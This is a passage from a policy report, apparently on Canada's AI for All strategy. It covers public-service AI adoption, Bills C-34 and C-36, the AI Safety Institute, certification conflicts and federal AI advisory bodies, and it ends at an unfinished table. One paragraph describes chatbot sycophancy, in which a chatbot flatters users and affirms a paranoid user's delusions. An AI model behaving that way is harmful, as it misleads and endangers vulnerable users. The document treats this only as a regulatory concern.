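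The government also plans to cut the public service by 10 percent by 2029, as Pringle reported. Departments may manage with fewer people if AI saves enough work, but if the cuts come first, the remaining staff will have to run the old systems while introducing new ones. Canada made this mistake with the Phoenix pay system, when departments cut their specialist pay staff before the system worked. From 2016, Phoenix paid tens of thousands of public servants incorrectly. The council could recommend that departments prove a system works before they cut the jobs it is meant to replace.

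#### Buying from Canadian companies

Digital Transformation Canada is also supposed to use federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies grow. This will sometimes conflict with its main task of improving services. A Canadian product may cost more or do less than a foreign one, and a department that buys it is spending part of its budget on industrial policy. The extra cost may be worthwhile, but officials should disclose it so that Parliament can judge.

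Cohere is again an obvious supplier, and Pichette's past matters here because he led Inovia Capital's investment in the company, according to *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026). Officials could reduce favouritism by comparing several products in a trial without knowing who made them.

#### Human review

ISED promises to keep a "human-in-the-loop" for "meaningful decisions and tasks", but doesn't define "meaningful". A 2019 Treasury Board directive is more precise. It requires departments to assess the impact of systems that help make decisions about people, and to leave the final decision to a human at the two highest of its four impact levels.

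Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone properly checks a recommendation. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a change of address but not to read a medical file. Officials will have even less time for each if departments lose staff while the number of applications stays the same.

The council could suggest a rule based on how a mistake would affect the applicant. For benefit claims, software might approve simple cases automatically, while an official would have to read the whole file before refusing one. The government would lose some money on wrongful approvals, which it could partly control by checking a random sample, but applicants would be less likely to lose income because an official had hurriedly accepted a computer's recommendation.

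## Advice on safety and democracy, and its weight against growth

Carney also asked the council for advice on AI safety and the protection of democracy. The government has committed much less money to these than to growth, and its two strongest measures on them were bills still before Parliament in early December 2026.

### The promises and their legal force

ISED made most of the promises below in the first pillar of AI for All. "Frontier" companies are those that build the most capable AI models.

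| Promise | Means | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger privacy rights | Bill C-36 | Yes, if passed |
| Online safety, including chatbots and sexual deepfakes | Bill C-34 | Yes, if passed |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Bill C-34 for social media, plus work on watermarking | Partly |
| Protecting elections from AI-enabled misinformation | No specific measure in the strategy | Undecided in the strategy |
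| Tracking AI risks and evaluating models | $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | No |
| Helping buyers identify trustworthy products | Canada Trusted AI Certification | Apparently not |
| Protection from cyber and security threats | Work with frontier companies and allies | No |

No Canadian law requires companies to test their most capable models for safety before release. The lapse of AIDA left the country "without specific and broad-based federal AI regulation", according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the new privacy bill has no AI part to replace it. Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to reduce certain risks to their users, which in practice would mean testing their products. But the government's description of the bill mentions no tests for other dangers, such as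 whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network.

### Online safety and chatbots

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, six days after the strategy. The bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on the operators of AI chatbots, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists seven kinds of harmful content, including content that encourages children to harm themselves, incites violence or foments hatred. Chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate such content or behave harmfully in other ways, and they would need emergency measures for crises. For example, if a teenager told a chatbot that she planned to kill herself, the operator might have to ensure that it directed her to a crisis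 line. Social media companies would have to label synthetic content and, as Osler explains, take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent (including sexual deepfakes) within 24 hours.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties. It could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026). In September Solomon promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026).

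Two AI safety advocates called the bill a good first step (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). One of them, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid man that his neighbours are spying on him may do serious damage without producing anything on the list of seven. The duty to reduce "harmful behaviour" might cover this, depending on how the Commission interprets it.

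The other advocate, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said that the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on details, most of which don't exist yet. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. They include which platforms the bill covers, he told a House of Commons committee on 1 December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). Culture Minister Marc Miller, who is responsible for the bill, has argued that the regulator should write the guidelines (Geist, 2026, *Regulator First, Rules Later*). Miller has a point, because chatbots change faster than Parliament can amend a statute, but leaving so much to be decided later was also a weakness of AIDA.

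Much of the debate so far has concerned social media rather than AI. The government intends to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, though the Commission could exempt services with good safeguards for children. Geist supports the bill's duty to act responsibly but wants the committee to drop the age limit, partly because adults would also have to prove their age. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August. In *Bill C-34* (2026), a review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, the Department of Justice Canada acknowledges that the bill engages freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search, among other rights.

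According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the House began second reading debate on 21 October and then sent the bill to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) explains that Miller will effectively decide which amendments pass because the Liberals have a majority.

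That gives the council an unusually direct way to influence a law. If it convinced Carney that the bill needed a change, he could ask Miller to accept one within weeks. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, has already told the committee that the bill should expressly require companies' safety plans to deal with addictive design and recommendation systems, among other things. The council could propose a similar requirement for chatbots, such as reporting how often a model encourages a user's delusions in tests.

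### Privacy and its new regulator

Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, would make privacy a fundamental right in federal law. It would also treat children's data as sensitive and restrict surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set a different price for each customer. Fines could reach $25 million, according to *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (Stan, 2026).

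This bill has moved more slowly than C-34. In the summer it was at second reading but had not been debated (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). On 19 September it was still waiting for the fall session (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026), and it had apparently gone no further by early December. Even if it passes soon, the pricing rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028. Solomon said in June that the government wanted to be "super careful" with them (The Canadian Press, *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026).

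The most controversial part of C-36 would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the independent Privacy Commissioner to the Digital Safety Commission. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, criticized this as needlessly risky in Law Bytes' *Episode 275*. OpenMedia, a campaign group, objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the new body would report to Solomon, who is also supposed to attract AI investment. AIDA's proposed commissioner would have had much the same conflict of interest.

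One advantage of a single regulator is that if a chatbot persuaded children to reveal secrets and its operator then sold the data, the same body could investigate both the conversation and the sale. But the government could get much of that benefit by letting two regulators share evidence, without giving up the independence of one of them. The choice between one regulator and two would be a good subject for the council because it affects both Miller's bill and Solomon's.

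### Elections and labels

Election misinformation is not one of the seven kinds of harmful content in C-34. Suppose that two days before a vote, someone posts a fake video of a candidate announcing that she has withdrawn. The platform would apparently have to label the video as synthetic, but would have no duty to reduce its spread unless it also incited hatred or violence.

A label helps only if the platform recognizes the fake and viewers notice the label. ISED also promises work on watermarking, in which AI developers build a hidden signal into everything their models produce so that software can detect it. Watermarking works fairly well when developers cooperate, but someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a model that adds no watermark, or try to remove the signal by editing the file.

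Labels therefore can't protect an election by themselves, and the government will also need a way to respond quickly. Since 2019 a panel of senior public servants has been responsible for warning the public about serious interference during a federal campaign. The council could advise on how convincing and widespread a fake has to be before the panel issues a warning, and whether the warning should come within hours. Warnings can draw more attention to a fake, so the panel shouldn't issue one every time.

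### The Safety Institute, certification and frontier companies

The $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is meant to help it track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The government launched the institute in 2024 with $50 million over five years, so if the new money is additional, it doubles the total. ISED does not mention any power to make a company hand over a model. Without that power, the institute can test models that anyone can download or use, but it needs the developer's consent to examine a model before release or without its safeguards.

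ISED wants the Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help buyers identify trustworthy products. It will also renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's work on AI standards, which can support testing and certification. In June, ISED didn't specify what "trustworthy" means, who will do the testing or whether companies will have to pay. An accounting tool could be trustworthy because it keeps data private, calculates correctly or works equally well in French and English, so a single badge for all of these would not tell a buyer much.

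ISED also promises to work with frontier companies and international partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from advanced AI. Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, after Carney spoke with other leaders (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). Such cooperation needs no legislation, so it can be quick, but a company can end it at any time.

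### Forty-four to one

The amounts Baker McKenzie lists for four growth programs (LIFT, the Regional AI Initiative, the Canadian Tech Growth Fund and the Compute Access Fund) total $2.2 billion, 44 times the $50 million.

The ratio exaggerates the difference. LIFT provides financing, much of which businesses should repay, and the growth fund buys shares that the government may later sell at a profit. The safety figure also leaves out federal support for LawZero, which could total $100 million or more.

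| What the comparison includes | Growth | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four programs and the Safety Institute | $2.2 billion | $50 million | 44 to 1 |
| The same, without LIFT | $1.7 billion | $50 million | 34 to 1 |
| The same, with $100 million for LawZero | $1.7 billion | $150 million | 11 to 1 |

The last ratio is also inaccurate because it leaves out growth spending, such as the public supercomputer and the $200 million health mission, and safety spending, such as the cost of running the Digital Safety Commission.

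A government can improve safety without spending much, because it can legally require companies to pay for it. If a rule made 50 companies spend an average of $1 million each on testing, it would produce as much safety work as the institute's new funding and add little to the budget. Growth policy depends much more on public money, since the government can't make businesses find profitable uses for AI by passing a law. Low spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that the government neglects it. The slow progress of the privacy bill and the lack of any testing requirement are better evidence.

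### Does trust lead to adoption?

ISED rejects the idea that safety and growth compete, writing in the strategy that "Trust is not a brake on innovation" because people will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous. White reported in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* that Solomon made a similar argument at the launch, saying the plan "will give people the confidence to use AI safely".

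The evidence comes mainly from surveys, including the one that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. ISED also reports that 34 percent of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36 percent think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. Only 24 percent have had any AI training.

These figures show that many Canadians are worried about AI, but not that worry keeps businesses from using it. Business adoption roughly tripled between 2024 and spring 2026, before Parliament had passed either bill. Most firms without AI see no benefit in it, and better crisis procedures in chatbots won't persuade them to buy it.

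Low use of AI could also be a cause of distrust rather than a result of it. People who have never learned to use AI may distrust it because it is unfamiliar, and become more comfortable after trying it at work. In that case, free courses would do more for adoption than new laws. But persuading people to trust an unreliable product makes them worse off, so the government should aim to make AI more trustworthy and let trust follow.

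Still, the argument holds for some uses. Whether safety measures help or hinder adoption depends on what the buyer already knows and what the measure requires.

Safety rules are most likely to raise adoption when a mistake would be serious and the buyer can't check the product. A small hospital may want software that reads scans but have nobody who can test it properly. If a competent outside body has tested it, the hospital can buy with more confidence, and the developer doesn't have to prove the same thing to every customer. Clear rules can also help firms that fear lawsuits by setting out what precautions a court or regulator expects.

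Safety testing can delay adoption, and the delay can itself do harm. ISED cites CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on, according to a study in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. If a group of similar wards had 100 unexpected deaths a year and the system worked equally well there, delaying it six months for more testing would result in about 13 more deaths. But a system that missed sick patients or overwhelmed nurses with false alarms could also kill people. The council should therefore ask what each additional month of testing is likely to reveal.

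Some measures are meant to prevent adoption. A shop whose only use of AI is to charge a worried parent more for medicine counts toward the 60 percent target. The restrictions in C-36 might end that use, which would benefit consumers but slightly reduce progress toward the target. The government's claim that trust speeds up adoption doesn't help with such cases, because the government has to decide that it doesn't want the use at all.

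### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the government relies too much on companies' good behaviour. Hislop (2026), in *Carney names AI council to advance Canada’s AI strategy*, covered the launch alongside earlier interviews with several of them. The columnist Andrew Coyne warned that competition can push companies to release products before adequate safeguards are in place, and that the public can't rely on the goodwill of "tech oligarchs". The computer scientist Francine Berman argued that governments should treat essential digital systems as critical infrastructure, like power or water systems. She compared AI with cars, which became safer over decades through better design, regulation and public pressure.

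Carmakers kept selling cars throughout, which supports ISED's view that safety and growth can go together. But making cars safer took a long time, and many people died in the meantime.

The council's mandate puts growth first, which gives these critics some support. But C-34 reached Parliament within a week of the strategy, and Carney appointed Bengio to the council.

Business leaders have made the opposite complaint. In September 2023 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support even a voluntary federal code for generative AI, arguing that Canada needed more builders rather than more referees. The best argument for his position is that strict rules may protect the largest companies from competition. A $200,000 safety test is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but it could use up a start-up's budget for two engineers.

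The penalties in C-34 have a similar effect. For any company with less than about $333 million in global revenue, $10 million is more than 3 percent, so a company with $5 million in revenue could in theory face a penalty of twice its annual sales. The Commission would probably not impose the maximum on so small a company. The government may exempt small services entirely, but it has not yet decided, and investors dislike waiting for the decision.

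Both sides have an interest in knowing the rules early. A founder who knows them can design a product to meet them, even if they are strict, but one who doesn't may overspend on lawyers or delay the launch, while users get no protection. The council could ask the government to publish draft regulations for chatbots before C-34 comes into force.

### Testing before release

Carney could ask the council whether the law should require developers to test their most capable models before releasing them in Canada. The main argument for this requirement follows from Coyne's warning. A company racing a competitor has a reason to cut testing short, while much of the damage from a missed danger falls on other people. If every company has to test, a careful one is at less of a disadvantage.

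The main difficulty is that Canada is a small market and most frontier developers are foreign. If Canadian approval took three months, some would release their models in Canada late or not at all, and Canadian firms would wait for tools their American competitors already had. The rule also wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack a Canadian hospital. Cohere is based in Toronto and couldn't easily avoid the rule, so it might weigh most heavily on the company the government most wants to see grow.

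The options differ in how much they delay and what they can prevent:

| Rule | Likely delay | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cooperate voluntarily | None | Problems that a willing developer agrees to fix |
| Developers must report their own test results before release | Short | Careless releases, if officials or the public react to the results |
| The Safety Institute must test the model, but can't block it | Weeks or months | Dangers that the developer missed or played down |
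| Developers need federal approval | Possibly months | Releases in Canada that officials consider too dangerous |

Testing every model would also use up the institute's $50 million. If, hypothetically, it tested 20 models a year at $500,000 each, the tests would cost $10 million a year and the money would run out in five years, leaving nothing for research.

A sensible recommendation would be to start by requiring developers of frontier models to report their tests, since they already run many. Canada could accept evaluations by trusted institutes abroad and run its own tests where it has particular concerns. For example, a chatbot's crisis procedures might work well in English but fail in Quebec French, and a foreign tester could easily miss this. Testing for such problems would give Canada's institute useful work that nobody else is likely to do.

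The case for federal approval is stronger if a model could cause irreversible harm. Even then, Canada would achieve much more by agreeing on a rule with larger countries, because developers can ignore Canada more easily than the United States and Europe. The council could recommend legislation that lets the government join such an agreement quickly, rather than a Canadian approval system that starts immediately. Bengio might reasonably object that if every government waits for the others, none will act. A reporting law with a fixed start date would partly answer him, since it would not depend on other countries.

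### Certifying a company the government part-owns

The second case is narrower but could come up soon. The government may buy shares in a company through the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, and the company may then apply for the Canada Trusted AI Certification. The government may also be one of the company's largest customers.

For example, the government might own 10 percent of a $400 million company whose software helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to see first. Certification testers might find that the software underestimates the pain of patients who speak neither English nor French well. If the testers refuse the certificate and the company's value falls by a quarter, the government loses $10 million and may have to explain to Parliament why it invested. If they grant the certificate, some patients may wait too long for care.

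Honest officials might well refuse the certificate anyway. But if they granted it to a better version of the product, a competitor whose product failed could still claim favouritism, and buyers could not check the claim. A certificate is useful only if people believe it, so even the appearance of a conflict of interest could ruin the program.

Barring companies with federal investment from certification would remove the conflict, but it would also punish them for accepting the money. Hospitals would then lose the certificate for the Canadian products the government wants them to buy. Selling the shares before certification would be cleaner, but it would defeat the purpose of the fund.

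The council could instead recommend that outside testers decide, using a published standard, with no involvement from the fund's managers or any minister. The testers would publish the reasons for each decision and disclose any federal stake in the company. Paying them a fixed fee from a common pool would be better than letting companies choose and pay their own testers, which would again give testers an incentive to be lenient. Hadfield's scheme also has to overcome that incentive.

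This would make certification slower and probably more expensive. The extra cost is clearly worthwhile for software that sorts emergency patients, but probably not for a tool that drafts marketing emails. The company behind such a tool could publish its own test results instead of applying for a certificate.

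## Earlier federal AI advisory bodies and what came of their advice

The National Council is the sixth AI advisory body that Liberal governments have announced since 2019, counting the temporary AI Strategy Task Force and the Culture Council. The table compares all except the Culture Council.

| Body | Start | Appointed by | Members | Task | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
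| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | May 2019 | Industry minister | 11 | Advise on AI in general | Continues; latest known meeting summary is from June 2025 |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | February 2025 | Industry minister | 10 | Advise on AI risks | Continues; no known meeting summaries |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | AI minister | 28 | Recommend contents for the new strategy | Finished |
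| AI and Labour Advisory Council | Announced May 2026 | AI minister | No known public list | Advise on AI and workers | Apparently meeting |
| National Council | October 2026 | Prime minister | 13 | Advise on AI for All, safety and democracy | No known meetings |

Navdeep Bains, then the innovation minister, launched the Advisory Council with Bengio and Foteini Agrafioti, a Royal Bank of Canada executive, as co-chairs (Lawes, 2019, *Agrafioti and Bengio to chair new Advisory Council on AI*). In March 2025 the government gave the council a stronger industry focus by adding executives from companies including Cohere and Canadian Tire, The Logic reported.

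The National Law Review reports that the government announced the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group on the same day, 6 March, but ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* dates its launch to February. Bengio chairs the group, which consists mostly of computer scientists and advises both the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Under its terms, the group is supposed to meet every six to eight weeks, which would mean 12 to 16 meetings by now. ISED's page includes the members' biographies and the terms but doesn't describe any meetings.

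The labour group that The Canadian Press mentioned in October is almost certainly the AI and Labour Advisory Council. Solomon said on 7 May that he was "just about to set up" such a group with union leaders (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI's impact on workers*). His office called it a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" (BetaKit, *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*). CUPE (2026), Canada's largest union, has since called for transparency, consultation and strong legal protections for workers at a federal meeting on labour and AI that seems to have taken place in September.

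### Overlapping remits

ISED's promise to "build on, rather than replace" the Advisory Council and the safety group implies that both will continue to exist and that the new members will start from their work. ISED doesn't explain how the bodies will divide their subjects, which overlap heavily. The Advisory Council's terms already cover business adoption, computing, safety research, AI in government, labour markets, culture, democracy and national security. Carney's main additions are national champions and a direct line to the prime minister.

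If the government were considering whether to make hospitals report serious AI errors, all four continuing bodies in the table could reasonably take up the question. They could also divide it, with the safety group defining a serious error, the labour council asking how to protect nurses who report one, and the National Council weighing the cost. Otherwise, Carney and his ministers may receive several answers to slightly different questions.

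Shared members make coordination easier. Bengio sits on the Advisory Council, the safety group and the National Council, and ISED's *Member biographies* shows that Pisano sits on both councils. But if all three groups recommended the same safety rule, Carney shouldn't treat that as three independent opinions.

Advisory Council members serve two-year terms, so those who joined in March 2025 will finish in March 2027 if their terms began when they joined. The minister's decision to renew or replace them will show how seriously the government takes the words "rather than replace".

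### The Advisory Council's published record

The Advisory Council's terms of reference, at fewer than 1,000 words, set out most of the details that are still unknown for the National Council. The minister appoints the members, can renew their terms once, and chooses co-chairs from among them. Members are volunteers and meet four to six times a year. ISED's staff draft the agenda with the co-chairs and write up the discussions.

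The terms also include rules on conflicts of interest. Individual members speak only for themselves and may not represent their firms, while ex officio members may give their organization's view. No member may use the position for anyone's gain, and all must avoid even apparent conflicts. When a member withdraws from a discussion, the minutes record it.

If the PCO copied these rules, the minutes would show whether Jacobs had left a discussion about Cohere. The rules would be harder to apply to Pichette, who could present the view of Digital Transformation Canada but not use his seat to benefit it. Explaining why the agency needs more engineers does both.

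Under the terms, ISED can also direct the council's program of work and must approve its reports before publication, so a council can have good public rules and still not be very independent.

ISED had posted summaries of 11 meetings by August 2026. The council met four times in 2022 and five times in 2023, as its terms require. There is then a 19-month gap in the summaries, from November 2023 to June 2025. Either the council did not meet during that time or ISED did not publish the summaries. The council's advice would have been useful then, because a House committee was studying AIDA and the government was setting up the AI Safety Institute.

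The summaries show what officials asked and roughly how members replied. In September 2022, members doubted that having a human make every high-impact decision was practical, or that it would prevent much harm. In February 2023, they asked whether AIDA would cover collective and environmental harms. ISED replied that it was considering this carefully, but the later amendments still defined harm as something that happens to an individual.

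Other discussions more closely matched what the government later did. In November 2023, members discussed the need for sovereign computing and more safety research. The federal budget five months later included $2 billion for computing and $50 million for the AI Safety Institute. The meeting summary doesn't name the members who spoke or record any reply from the minister, so readers can't tell whether the discussion influenced the budget. They also can't tell who withdrew from the discussion, because withdrawals are recorded in the minutes and ISED posts only summaries.

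### The task force and its critics

Solomon already had the Advisory Council when he announced the AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025. He wanted recommendations within 30 days and said, "We can't talk ourselves to death on this," according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*. Members were to consult their own networks on one of eight themes. Hemmadi (2025), in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders*, noted that few task force members sat on either of the two existing bodies.

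Sources disagree about the task force's size, apparently because it grew. The launch lists have 26 names. The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025) counted 27 on 8 October and mentioned a member from a public sector union, presumably Sarah Ryan of CUPE. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28, the same number given in AI for All. Its two additions to the launch lists are Ryan and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student.

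Scassa told The Canadian Press that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies." She wanted more attention to the risks to culture, the environment and workers. She also objected that asking members to consult their networks sounded like "insider networking." A spokesperson for Solomon answered that the group was diverse, with people "from across Canada as well as across sectors."

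The official list supports both statements, but the spokesperson's does not rebut Scassa's. By main affiliation, 12 of the 28 members came from companies or investment firms and eight from universities. One more led a technology business group, and another led a think tank that favours lighter regulation. The choice of themes also tilted the work toward business. Solomon assigned 13 members to adoption, commercialization, scaling companies and infrastructure, and four to safety and public trust.

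The government later created separate councils for two of the subjects Scassa named, labour and culture. It has not announced one for the environment.

### What the task force recommended

The 28 members submitted 32 reports, which ISED published in February 2026. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, for which a reporter read all 348 pages, found that their advice often conflicted. The table compares some of their proposals with AI for All.

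| Member | Proposal | What AI for All contains | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Five "moonshots", each with one measurable goal | AI Missions Program, starting with $200 million for health | Close in form |
| Patrick Pichette | The world's cheapest safe data centres, for countries that want control of their data | Large data centres under Canadian control | Partial |
| Michael Bowling, computer scientist | More AI research chairs | An increase from 130 chairs to nearly 200 | Close |
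| Olivier Blais, AI consultant | A Canadian trust label for generative AI | Canada Trusted AI Certification | Close |
| Taylor Owen, media and technology scholar | Online harms rules that cover AI, with a new commission | A promise of online safety laws, followed by Bill C-34 | Close |
| Doyin Adeyemi | Bans on the most dangerous uses of AI | No such bans | Dropped |
| Natiea Vinson, First Nations Technology Council | $5.2 billion to close the First Nations connectivity gap by 2030 | More fibre and satellite links, with no such sum or deadline | Mostly dropped |

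#### Agrawal's moonshots and the AI Missions Program

Agrawal wanted projects that would help many Canadians, could not succeed without AI and would not attract enough private money. His health project would cut the time between referral and definitive treatment tenfold, so a patient who now waits 30 weeks would wait three (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*). Shorter waits benefit patients and employers across the country, but no company can collect most of that value, so Agrawal argued that the government has to lead.

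Measurable targets are the central feature of a moonshot, and AI missions are supposed to have them too. For the first mission, ISED lists better access to primary care, shorter emergency room waits, fewer avoidable visits and less paperwork for doctors, but it gives no number for any of these aims.

The $200 million budget is also small for such an ambition. It is less than 0.1% of the well over $350 billion Canada spends on health care each year. Provinces run the hospitals, so the federal government can't reorganize them. AI could help schedule operating rooms, but it can't replace a missing surgeon or nurse.

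AI for All separately lists $100 million for a national health data project and $100 million to extend VITAL, a platform that connects hospital data, to five more provinces. Together these equal the mission's budget, so they may be the same money, though ISED doesn't say so. If they are, the first mission will mainly connect databases. That could be very useful, but in *Canada Needs an AI ‘Moonshot’*, Agrawal criticizes AI policy for focusing on tools and platforms instead of results.

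In the same column he argues that people should judge a national strategy by what it improves for Canadians, "not by how widely AI is deployed". The government took up something close to his idea for one program, but it kept 60 percent adoption as a main target of AI for All, which is the measure he rejects.

#### Pichette's data centres and pension money

AI for All includes parts of Pichette's plan to sell cheap, safe computing abroad. ISED describes Canada's cold climate and clean electricity as cost advantages, and wants data centres that foreign governments can't switch off. But the large centres it plans to support are for "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", and it doesn't promise the world's cheapest computing. Offering the lowest price could require selling scarce electricity at a discount, and households and other businesses might end up paying for that discount.

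He also asked Ottawa to declare Cohere the national champion in language models and give it contracts worth more than $1 billion each. AI for All praises Cohere at length and promises to help keep such companies in Canada, but it includes no such contracts. The Logic reported that members of Parliament questioned Pichette in November 2026 about his ties to Cohere, in which his former firm had invested.

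Pichette's boldest proposal was to make Canada's eight largest pension funds put one percent of their assets into a new technology fund for five years, and eventually five percent into technology and other priority industries. AI for All contains no such requirement. CPP Investments alone manages more than $700 billion, so five percent would be over $35 billion, at least 70 times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund. That might give Canadian companies all the capital they could use, but it could also force pension managers into poor investments because there are too few good ones. If he raises the idea again on the National Council, he will have to persuade Graham, who runs CPP Investments.

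#### Safety proposals

Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed an amended online harms law that would cover AI platforms, and a digital safety commission that could audit social media and consumer AI, give orders and impose penalties. Four months after ISED published the report, the government introduced Bill C-34, which matches both proposals. Owen's safety recommendations have a clearer counterpart in a bill than any of the others.

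The government was less receptive to bans. Adeyemi wanted to prohibit uses such as systems that judge guilt and real-time biometric surveillance. A ban on such surveillance would prevent police from scanning every face at a demonstration, however accurate the software was. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, also called for "red lines". AI for All does not list forbidden uses, although C-36 would restrict surveillance pricing.

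It also doesn't require firms to report security incidents. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's electronic intelligence agency, recommended mandatory reporting for firms with large or widely used models. She wanted them to report near-misses as well. If an attacker almost stole a model, a report could warn other companies before the next attempt succeeded. ISED mentions the value of monitoring and reporting incidents but doesn't list a duty to report among its planned actions.

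### Why a match does not prove influence

BetaKit picked out three proposals from each member, or 84 in all, and AI for All contains about 60 planned actions. With lists that long, several items would match even if no official had read the reports.

Members also contradicted each other. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Daniel Debow, who chairs the think tank Build Canada, opposed new AI regulation, while Adeyemi and Wells wanted strict rules. The government's eventual policy included rules for chatbots but no general AI law, which gave each side part of what it wanted.

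Some proposals resembled policies the government already had. Its 2024 online harms bill, which lapsed with AIDA, had already proposed a Digital Safety Commission. Owen had also advised the Liberals on online harms before the task force, so he may have influenced C-34 more through that work than through his 2025 report. The addition of chatbots is better evidence that the task force had influence, because both Owen and Adeyemi recommended covering them. But Adeyemi modelled the recommendation on a California law that officials could have read themselves.

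The missions, too, may have come from Agrawal, task force member Cari Covent, the European Union or all three. Covent, a technology executive, proposed "AI Mission Canada" programs and gave tools to shorten hospital waits as an example. That name is closer to the government's name for the program than Agrawal's "moonshots". The European Union had been running research missions for years.

The closest match in wording is with a proposal from Sam Ramadori of LawZero, who recommended a coalition of middle powers that "pools capital, compute, and research". AI for All describes a coalition of democracies "who pool research, talent, compute, and procurement power". Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance soon after the reports came out, and later agreed to fund LawZero. Ramadori's report may plausibly have helped, but Carney has promoted cooperation among middle powers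 on many subjects, and LawZero was also talking to the government directly.

Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the task force, told a parliamentary committee that much of what its members heard "informs" the strategy, according to openparliament.ca. He saw the work more closely than outsiders did, but he also had a reason to think it had mattered. His statement could refer to anything from a new program to a minor change in wording.

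The task force did lead to seats on the National Council for two of its members, Agrawal and Pichette, who both worked on scaling companies and attracting investment. None of the four members assigned to safety and public trust sits on the council. As a council member, Agrawal can press for the numerical targets that the health mission lacks, while Adeyemi would have to argue for bans from outside.

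Better evidence of influence would be a draft of AI for All written before the reports arrived, or a government reply to each recommendation. House of Commons committees can require the government to respond to their reports within 120 days. Carney could adopt the same deadline for responding to the National Council's recommendations, except those that concern national security.

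## The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture

On 19 November 2026, Culture Minister Marc Miller and Evan Solomon named the 12 members of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture and convened their first meeting. The Culture Council covers a single sector, but its members face a dispute over whether companies need permission to train AI on copyrighted works, an issue the government left out of AI for All.

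### From Banff to the first meeting

The two ministers announced the council at a summit on AI and culture that the federal government and the Banff Centre for Arts and Creativity hosted in Banff, Alberta, from 15 to 17 March 2026. The Government of Canada's *What We Heard at The National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture* records 314 participants from arts organizations, technology companies, universities, labour and Indigenous organizations, and governments.

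Many participants distrusted AI companies, and one said, "You can't have a tool that's based on stolen work." Participants argued that unresolved legal and ethical questions were holding back adoption more than lack of interest. This fits ISED's theory that trust leads to adoption, but information and cultural industries already use AI more than any other sector in Statistics Canada's survey. That category includes software publishers and telecoms, so it may hide reluctance among book publishers and film producers.

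Solomon said one lesson of the summit was that the cultural and technology sectors should stop working separately. According to the Canadian League of Composers, the ministers planned a council of 12 rotating members that would meet every six months. They then took eight months to name the members, during which the government published AI for All.

In April the House of Commons heritage committee proposed giving culture a place within the older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence instead. Its *List of Recommendations* includes a working group on culture within that council and at least two more council members from the cultural community, one of them from Quebec. Those members would have been present when a general AI body discussed computing or adoption. The ministers' separate council can examine cultural questions in more depth, but its members have no say in those wider discussions.

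### The twelve members

Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) gives each member's organization.

| Group | Member | Organization |
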